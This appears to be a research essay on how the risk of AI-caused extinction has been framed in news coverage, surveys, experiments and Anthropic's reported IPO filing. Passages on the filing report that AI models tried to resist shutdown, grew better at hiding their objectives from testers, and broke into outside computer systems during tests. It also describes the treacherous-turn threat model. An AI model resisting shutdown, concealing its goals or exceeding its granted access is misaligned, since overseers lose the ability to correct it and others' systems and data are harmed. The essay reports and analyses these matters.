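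All of these risks could affect Anthropic itself. Ortutay quotes a warning that the company's models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or "reputational harm" and so hurt the business. A serious accident with another company's AI could do the same by turning the public against the whole industry. Nolan reports that Anthropic also doubted it could insure itself, because a big enough disaster might exceed what all the world's insurers together could pay.

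Chakravorti objects that this leaves out how AI could harm everybody else. With the charity Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks from investigations, court cases, technical reports and the media. He found that the filing omits several harms in the register. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of skills.

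Chakravorti is recommending his own register, and he wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public. Even so, his comparison is a useful counterexample to the idea that familiar harms always displace extinction, because Anthropic included extinction and left out harms that had already happened to particular people.

The filing also includes more of the original argument than most trend reports do. It lists several parts of that argument as risks to the business and a few as events that had already happened.

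| Older argument | What Anthropic told investors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's badly worded goal | "Errors in objective specification" could lead AI systems to do harm on their own | ABC News |
| Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off | AI models, including its own, had tried to resist being shut down | Mills |
| Bostrom's treacherous turn | Its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | Nolan |
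| Machines that improve machines | With AI contributing to research, progress might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Ortutay |

Omohundro's prediction that an AI would resist being switched off to protect its goal has changed the most in status. He deduced it for a hypothetical chess robot, and by 2026 a company was telling investors that its products had done something similar. These attempts don't prove that he was right about the cause. A model can resist because it has a goal to protect, as he predicted, or because it imitates the many stories in its training data in which machines resist.

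### "The wildest IPO risk factors in history"

Journalists had been looking forward to the filing's risk factors. *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), from Semafor's business desk, called ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and parodied how lawyers might word it. In the parody, the company can't guarantee that its products will not cause the collapse of civilisation, and its managers consider this acceptable in pursuit of their noble mission. The article appeared in September, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

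When Anthropic's actual IPO document came out, Mills called it "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan thought its disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the list of risks as "unusually exhaustive".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, had almost the opposite reaction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as "prosaic", an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it was playing down the danger "quite a lot".

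The sentence, which ABC News printed in full, supports his point about the grammar. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and then mentions researchers, regulators and others who share the concerns. Anthropic does not say that it shares them. The sentence is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in general, and the danger it describes arises if people build or run them without proper safeguards and is greatest if they are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". These are mostly things people might do wrong with a machine, and a reader could easily conclude that careful companies have little to fear.

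Much of this disappeared in the headlines. ABC News wrote that Anthropic "says its products could pose" an existential risk, although the company had written about advanced AI in general and about other people's concerns. Bloomberg presented the concerns as a warning by Anthropic. Reporters had treated Musk's hedged warning similarly in 2014, and in both cases the shorter version was more alarming than the original.

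The two readings differ mainly because they compare the filing with different things. The journalists compared it with other prospectuses, which warn about competitors and interest rates, so even a heavily qualified sentence about the end of humanity looked extraordinary. Mowshowitz compared it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. "Concerns have been raised" is a very mild description of the views of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

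Mowshowitz is less convincing about alignment. Anthropic told investors, in legal language, roughly that its models had become better at hiding their faults from the people who test them. Ordinary engineered products don't do that, so this is the least prosaic part of the argument, even though "errors in objective specification" sounds like an entry in a list of software bugs.

Mowshowitz also noticed that self-improving AI, one of the old dangers, had become a business strategy. He writes that Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop", so that AI does the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors had presented repeated self-improvement as the way people might lose control. The prospectus describes it both as a danger and as something the company has to achieve.

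### What a disclosure shows about belief

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the filing carries more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings. It says that talking about extinction had for years done the company little harm and helped it look more responsible than its competitors, whereas managers are legally liable for what they state in a risk factor about what they believe could go wrong.

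Companies can be held liable for what they tell investors about risk, but mostly when they say too little. A manager who thinks extinction almost impossible would still have a reason to mention it, because former employees are warning about it in public and investors could sue over not being told. Readers therefore can't tell from the warning whether the company is frightened or its legal department is cautious.

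Anthropic also had a reason to write less. As Chakravorti noticed, it warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If a model did serious damage, the victims' lawyers could quote the company's past warnings to show that it knew about the danger. This might explain the mild wording that annoyed Mowshowitz, whatever the managers privately think.

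The statements about past events are much better evidence. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. One gained administrator privileges, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. The company added that it had found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Investors can check claims like these against logs and witnesses, and a false one would be far more dangerous to the company than a gloomy prediction. The disclosures therefore show what Anthropic knew, although we can't tell from them how worried it was.

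Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any IPO before it, and the share price rose on the first day, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

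A share price is a poor test of whether anyone on Wall Street believed the warning. Extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so even somebody who thinks it fairly likely has no financial reason to buy supermarket shares instead. A smaller disaster that ruined only Anthropic should affect the price much more, but nobody can tell from the price alone how likely investors thought that was.

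A second prospectus from a leading AI company would make it easier to tell how much of the wording was Anthropic's own choice. OpenAI had been preparing one, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in September that the company was pausing its plans to go public (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). The headline of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that the legal press already expects others to follow Anthropic. Lawyers often copy risk factors from earlier filings, so "existential risks to humanity" could become a standard phrase that companies include because their competitors did.

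## Did sharing space with bias and jobs dilute the concern?

Anthropic's prospectus listed human extinction alongside staff turnover and protests against data centres, and reporters put extinction in their headlines. Most lists of AI risks don't get that kind of coverage. In those lists, bias and lost jobs could have diluted the concern by taking up so much space that people seldom read about loss of control. Or people may have read about it but taken it less seriously because it appeared alongside more familiar problems.

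### How much space it got

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the harms named in English-language articles about AI from national news outlets. The articles date from January 2022 to October 2024, so they include the wave of public warnings that followed ChatGPT. GPT-4o, a language model, picked out 16,312 articles from 27 countries that named at least one harm or risk. It summarised each harm in a sentence, 47,731 in all, and sorted the sentences into categories. An article that named several harms can count in more than one row below.

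| Harm or risk | Share of articles | Number of articles (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, including lost jobs | 25.3% | 4,130 |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance | 14.2% | 2,320 |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 2,120 |
| Harmful content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% | 1,350 |
| Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 7.2% | 1,180 |
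| Environment | 1.9% | 300 |

Extinction got much less coverage than the concerns it usually appeared with. For every article that raised extinction as a concern, nearly two raised bias and about three and a half raised economic harm.

But 1,180 articles in 34 months is more than one a day. The real number must be higher, because paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from reading about three-quarters of the articles they identified. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of the *New York Times*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since one covers a single newspaper and the other 157 outlets. Still, a reader in 2023 probably saw the idea far more often than a reader in 1995, even though it was a small part of what newspapers wrote about AI.

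Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage. They were more surprised by how little journalists wrote about harmful content and harm to mental health, which already affect individuals severely. Extinction got almost as many articles as harmful content and about four times as many as the environment.

The count can't show that stories about bias and jobs displaced stories about extinction, because an editor without a story about a biased hiring program might have run one about superintelligence or one unrelated to AI. The researchers also didn't report how often extinction and bias appeared in the same article, which matters most for the claim about readers.

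### Errors in the count

Two authors sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. They then compared GPT-4o's labels with their own. GPT-4o averaged a modest 0.60 across all categories on a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives.

GPT-4o did better on extinction. It found about 36 of the 38 summaries that the two people had put in that category, but it also added about 12 that didn't belong. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the whole collection, the true share of articles in that category was nearer 6 percent than 7. That correction is rough because it depends on so few cases.

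The figures for bias and jobs are harder to check because the researchers published accuracy scores only for the broader groups that contain them. In those groups, about a third of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. Economic harm is so far ahead of extinction that errors of this size are unlikely to reverse the order. The gap between extinction and bias is smaller, so its exact size is less certain.

The instructions for GPT-4o, printed in the appendix, also contain a mistake. They define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because another category's definition was pasted in. If GPT-4o received that text, it must have based its labels on the category's name rather than its definition, since they matched the human labels fairly well.

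The count mostly omits articles in other languages and outlets that charge readers. Those outlets probably run more of the long pieces with room for the whole argument, so the count may miss some of the best explanations.

### Who reads about extinction, and who reads about bias

Right-leaning outlets raised extinction in 9.1 percent of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent. Among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, the share was 23.1 percent, but the sample contained very few of their articles. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in North America.

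Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at politics in their follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, this time using seven categories from MIT's repository of AI risks. GPT-4o was much more accurate with these categories, averaging 0.90 on a sample of 300 harms that people had sorted.

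The drawback was that extinction no longer had its own category. It fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which made up 20 percent of the American articles and also included chatbots that give bad answers. The totals alone don't show that left-leaning American outlets mostly covered ordinary failings, such as crude safeguards that users can easily get round, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation.

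The meaning of "bias" varied just as much. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets. Many of those right-leaning articles were about AI that disfavours conservatives, or about the Gemini model's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turns down black applicants, and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after face recognition software misidentified her.

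It is hard to generalize about how mentioning bias alongside extinction affects concern about extinction, because the kind of bias and the reader's politics both vary. A conservative who reads about "woke" chatbots and then about extinction has read a very different list from a liberal who first reads about bias in mortgage lending.

### Why neighbouring topics might matter

The usual argument for dilution is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so every new worry has to take something from the others. The psychologist Elke Weber used this idea in 2010 to explain why people pay too little attention to climate change. According to Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, she thought people could move worry from one issue to another. She wrote that attention is "small and very finite", unlike money, which can be saved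 or borrowed.

Agar and Vilaça apply the idea in reverse. They fear that superintelligence takes worry away from climate change, because Skynet is a far better villain than carbon dioxide. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence, such as a scientific report that the damage is growing faster than expected, from worry that grows because of something that carries no evidence, such as a film with good actors. They suspect that films account for part of the recent worry about superintelligence, although they accept that ChatGPT's abilities justified worrying "a bit more".

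They offer no data on how worry moves between issues, and no estimate of how much worry superintelligence deserves. They also weaken their own argument by pointing out that humanity's pool of worry is very large, so a cancer researcher can ignore climate change if enough other people worry about it.

Weber's remark about money is about attention rather than fear. One article can leave a reader more afraid of two things, even though nobody can read two articles at once. The finite pool therefore explains a shortage of column space better than it explains why a reader would take an item less seriously.

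Research on drug advertising offers a more direct reason to expect dilution. American television adverts for prescription drugs have to mention side effects, and the lists mix strokes and suicidal thoughts with headaches and dry mouth. Axios' *Drug ads may overwhelm consumers* (2019) describes an experiment with a print advert for the sleeping pill Lunesta. People who read the real advert, which listed two major side effects and two minor ones, thought the drug was safer than people who read a version with only the major ones. The same thing happened with a radio advert for another drug, Cymbalta.

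People seem to average the items instead of adding them up. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and it also occurs with irrelevant facts. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* gives the example of a student called Tom. Details about his grandparents and his occasional games of pool made people give less weight to his study habits, which were the only relevant information.

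A reader who averages in this way could find AI less alarming after reading the World Economic Forum's 2016 list of nine problems, which included chatbots and addictive games, than after reading an article about extinction alone. But the people in the experiment rated the whole drug, whereas the claim about AI concerns one item on the list. After reading a long list, someone could think AI in general is fairly safe and still fear extinction as much as before.

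Bias and mass unemployment are also much more serious than a side effect like dry mouth. If the comparison with drugs holds, trivial problems, such as a chatbot's bad manners, are the most likely to weaken concern about existential risk when listed beside it. Two other grave problems should weaken it much less.

The opposite effect is also possible. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that talk of doomsday makes privacy breaches, misinformation and lost creative work look "trifling". If people judge dangers by contrast, extinction would seem more serious when listed with smaller problems, and those problems would seem less serious. Common sense can support either result, so a plausible argument isn't much use unless it is tested on readers.

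### What headlines about extinction did to other worries

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people for three experiments in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American recruits, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read headlines about its immediate harms, and a third read headlines praising its benefits. Each person in these groups read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

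Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits by how capable AI is of causing each, how likely each is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines, compared with reading none. "Clear" means the result held up after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
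|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28, clear | Not reported | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18, clear | Not reported | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, no effect |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

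The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point. That is small but not trivial for a minute or two of reading. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points and no longer clear after the correction.

People who read about catastrophe did not consistently worry less about immediate harms. In February they worried slightly more. In May their worry fell by 0.42, the largest number in the table, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and the bigger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. The June figures are roughly compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so they count against a distraction as large as the May result but don't rule out a small one.

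This is evidence against the simple version of the finite pool. If the amount of worry were fixed, a rise in one fear about AI should have come with a fall in another, and it generally didn't. Worry might still have moved away from subjects other than AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues, which would more closely test what Agar and Vilaça fear for climate change, but their article doesn't report the results.

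People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. Asking about the next ten years may have widened the gap in likelihood, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 would have to rate it unlikely in that period.

Hoes and Gilardi asked whether attention to extinction reduces concern about bias and jobs. People can easily misread this as a test of dilution, but it doesn't show whether attention to bias and jobs reduces concern about extinction, because one effect can exist without the other.

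Another researcher could answer part of the question from Hoes and Gilardi's published data, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi plotted those ratings but did not report an estimate of the effect in their text. Such an estimate would still not show the effect of reading a mixed set of headlines, as readers of a list do, because nobody in the experiments read one.

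### Which messages make people act

Campaigners have tested messages about existential risk directly against messages about other AI concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules for AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

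Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method doesn't let people call every message important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

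The result fits the view that people respond to dangers they can picture in their own lives, but it doesn't show that messages about jobs made anyone less worried about extinction. Readers who had to choose one message may have found both frightening. Someone who fears extinction may also choose the message about jobs because they see no point in a petition about extinction.

Three messages are also few for a theme as large as this. In the mental health theme, a single message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real pulled down an average that was otherwise around zero. Different wording in the extinction messages might likewise have led to a better or worse result.

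Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail, but they did have a strategy to defend. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. The survey didn't measure any of these tendencies, so it can't show which of them, if any, explains the low score.

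These campaigners use worries about jobs and children to get people to care about AI at all. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Seismic found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If the strategy works, those worries will win support for rules that also reduce existential risk, rather than diluting concern about it.

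The answer depends on which rules people demand. A law that protects children from chatbots may also give regulators experience and legal powers they could later apply to more dangerous systems, but compensation for workers who lose their jobs wouldn't make a superintelligent machine easier to switch off. The survey covered only the choice of message, so it doesn't show whether people who act out of concern about jobs go on to support measures against loss of control.

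Trippenbach and colleagues also mention that in various polls, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure has held steady. If years of coverage of other harms had diluted the concern, the figure would probably have fallen. This is weak evidence against dilution, because AI was becoming more capable over the same years, which could have raised concern enough to offset a decline.

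### The charge of distraction

Most of the public argument has been about the opposite danger, that talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, at the expense of people who know about the harms AI already causes.

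In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A subject can therefore come to dominate public debate even if the people who raised it never asked anyone to ignore other subjects.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, make a more careful case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in principle help each other. The problem they see is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a figure so large that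 no present harm can outweigh it, including a serious violation of someone's rights.

They also doubt the 1 percent figure, because probabilities for an AI catastrophe come from asking experts to guess about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with coin tosses.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered Nature directly in *Big bang, low bar*. The title is meant as a slogan for his rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would damage its seals. The managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

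Price suggests that a machine that might kill everyone should, as a very crude limit, be at least as safe as commercial flights, which have about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Nature's editors would have needed to be extraordinarily confident to dismiss a danger by that standard, and he doubts they had the expertise.

Price admits the rule's well-known weakness, which is that anybody can block anything by describing a big enough disaster if tiny probabilities count. He replies that the probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", since leading scientists take the danger seriously. That reply depends on the guesses that Müller and Spielkamp distrust. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people facing a new risk have to use rough expert judgment. He is right about that, though the engineers were judging a part they had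 designed, and nobody has yet designed a superintelligence.

Price's rule also gives people a reason to worry about extinction without settling whether that worry leads them to neglect biased software. He answers that rules for AI have to deal with both kinds of risk, and he sees no reason why the same community can't work on them together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that accepting the danger of extinction is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

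*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the charge of distraction into claims that can be checked: that talk of extinction raised investment in AI, put executives in charge of the debate, and turned companies and politicians towards the future, and that these changes drew attention away from present harms.

The researchers conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. Investment did rise steeply, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have influence in most industries, and usually use it to play dangers down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against faked images and other current harms, but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. One of the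 researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letters of 2015, so he isn't a neutral judge, but readers can check the laws and the veto.

Newsom's decisions also offer a little evidence on dilution. If extinction had been crowding out other harms in California, the bill on catastrophic risk should have had the best chance, but he rejected it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers more generally moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit. It supports the shift, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. In this trade-off, existential risk received lower priority. But governments may have lost interest for other reasons, such as competition with China, and a choice between priorities doesn't show that officials found extinction less believable than before.

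Both accusations also assume that attention to AI is fixed, so that more attention to extinction means less for bias, and vice versa. Someone who believes only one of them needs a reason why the effect runs in a single direction. BMJ's reason is that a spectacular danger may make ordinary ones look small. But that counts against dilution, because it implies that extinction usually seems the more important danger.

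### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have given different readers the same passage about extinction and changed only the topics around it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a 13-minute talk on the danger by Nate Soares, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation. Everyone there heard about extinction at length rather than as one item in a list, so the survey could show whether the event persuaded them, but not whether neighbouring topics would have weakened its effect.

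A proper test would need five groups of readers:

- One group reads a short item on extinction, about as long as the one in the Forum's list.
- Another reads the same item among equally short ones on bias, jobs and privacy.
- A third gets the same item among trivial problems, such as rude chatbots and addictive games.
- A fourth reads a full page that explains why a machine with a badly worded goal might resist correction.
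- The last group reads that page together with equally full ones on bias, jobs and privacy.

Readers who get only one item would also read something unrelated to AI, so everyone spends about the same time reading. The researchers would shuffle the order of the items, because otherwise an effect of coming last could look like an effect of appearing with other items.

Everyone would then estimate the probability of extinction from AI and rate how serious the danger is and how much governments should do about it. These ratings should be separate from any ranking, which would force extinction down whenever another concern moved up. The Harvard survey has suitable wording for the probability question. Asking why someone might be unable to switch a machine off would show whether readers had understood the argument or only remembered a frightening word. Repeating the questions a month later would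 show whether any effect lasted.

The study would need to be fairly large. Five headlines about extinction moved Hoes and Gilardi's readers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and neighbouring topics might undo half of that. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a reasonable guess for such a scale, researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Five groups would take about 7,250 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

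If readers of the short item worry less when it appears with bias and jobs, then sharing space does dilute the concern. If only the trivial problems have that effect, editors could avoid it by listing the item with more serious ones. If the full page persuades readers whatever it appears with, and the short item never does, the problem is the item's length, and removing bias and jobs from the list would not help.

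## Did mainstream coverage make the concern respectable?

An item in a list of technology trends can change what readers feel able to say in public without making them more worried. The claim that coverage made the concern respectable assumes that famous people stated the worry and newspapers repeated it so often that official bodies had to respond, if only to disagree. On this account, a scientist who shared the worry could then cite a government report instead of a film, and risk less ridicule by speaking up. If so, the coverage should have come before the concern became respectable, and better AI should not explain the change equally well.

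### The official replies of 2016

The Obama administration responded to Musk's and Hawking's warnings within two years. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described machines that escape human understanding and leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Officials said they raised this scenario because it had long been a subject of science fiction and "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to it.

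White House officials acknowledged the worry about superintelligence but said that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", a line that Engadget quoted in *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). The officials argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund some research on more capable systems. MIRI, the institute that Muehlhauser had led, called this "very promising" in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

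Obama told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". He saw some sense in agreeing on milestones that would show general intelligence was approaching, but he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* noted his remark in the same interview that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the "singularity".

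The administration had also asked for public comments, and the ones MIRI selected show that the worry had spread and that some respondents dismissed it. A Boeing employee wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Bostrom's institute proposed research on machines that would not resist interruption. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "high-school debate clubs". MIRI picked comments about safety, so they don't show how common the subject was among all the responses.

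Two associations of AI researchers objected to the people publicizing the concern. The main American one wrote that most researchers doubted Bostrom's claims, which prominent people from other disciplines had reinforced in the popular media. The other complained that journalists featured "celebrity non-experts". These complaints resemble Galanos's point about prestigious outsiders, and they suggest that fame brought the subject to officials' attention while making it less respectable among scientists. But the American association also asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", so it supported safety research even though it objected to the talk of superintelligence.

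Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had conceived, reached a similar verdict in September 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own. Bostrom did not think the threat was imminent either. Etzioni was one of the report's 17 authors.

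The press turned even this reassurance into a story about robots. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* is typical. A month later, Mlot (2016), in *White House*, reported on the government's document under a headline whose message was not to worry about killer robots. By the end of 2016, press coverage had drawn an official response to the worry, which politely dismissed it.

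### What researchers could say to each other

It is hard to tell from official reports whether scientists could voice the worry with less penalty, which is the step that matters most. The best testimony comes from David Krueger, who started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, when it was one of the few centres of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In his memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, he recalls a colleague asking over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. He answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He found that most of the experts had not thought about the risk much. Before he arrived, he had considered that possibility, but also that they might have good reasons not to worry or might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity.

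After Bostrom's book came out, simplified versions in the media annoyed virtually all the AI researchers Krueger knew, who considered them ignorant speculation. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play the concerns down, and argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio also sent the research group an article criticising the open letter of January 2015, although his own name is on that letter.

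Krueger replied to everyone, and a 66-message discussion followed, with 21 messages from him and 11 from Bengio. He reprints his first message, which is better evidence than his memory because he wrote it at the time. He told his colleagues that research on the risks of very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", and he thought some distortion in the popular media was "a small price to pay" for awareness. By his account, the coverage convinced hardly anyone in the laboratory but made the subject impossible to avoid.

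Newspapers had much less to do with the next change Krueger describes, most of which happened before ChatGPT and the enormous coverage that followed it. From about 2020, language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that only specialists could reliably draw out. Methods for making a model do what people wanted became commercially valuable, and alignment became an ordinary research topic, usually without any mention of extinction. In 2021 and especially 2022, professors as experienced as Krueger began asking him what they should do about extinction. Some hinted at the subject first to see how others would react, so it was still embarrassing to raise.

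Carlini's account of his own change of mind, in *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, also suggests that better AI was the cause. When OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the dangers of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, he went on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, but Carlini now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to do harm.

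Krueger has an interest in saying that his critics have come round, since he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction and, according to the podcast For Humanity, has since started a campaigning nonprofit. Surveys partly support his account. When AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2016, about half wanted society to give safety research higher priority, and by 2022 the share was 69 percent. But in both years the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent.

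More researchers thought the work worth doing, while the typical estimate of the danger stayed the same. That is roughly what we would expect if the concern had become respectable. But the polls can't show whether newspapers or GPT-3 made the work seem worthwhile.

### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and they wanted governments to force the companies to stop if they refused. Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter.

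The letter justified the pause with four questions. The first two were about machines flooding the media with propaganda and the automation of all jobs, including fulfilling ones. The last two, which Brookings quotes, were about "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute grouped these concerns much as the trend lists did, with present-day harms first and the gravest item last.

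No leading laboratory paused. The demand also made the signers' motives easy to attack, because Musk had set up his own AI company that same month and stood to gain if his rivals stopped.

After nine years of articles about Hawking, Musk and Gates, officials could still laugh at the subject. Krueger (2023) describes a White House press conference in *Facing ai extinction*, a comment article for *New Scientist* that April. A reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter.

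The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the second statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, which Brookings also quotes, the signers ask the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Hinton, who had left Google weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers.

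Pandemics and nuclear war are very different risks from bias and effects on jobs. Governments already have ministries, treaties and stockpiles for them, and planning for a pandemic that may not come is seen as a reasonable thing for a health minister to do. From the comparison, readers could understand what kind of problem this was supposed to be, but not how AI would cause it. The sentence also includes no remedy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

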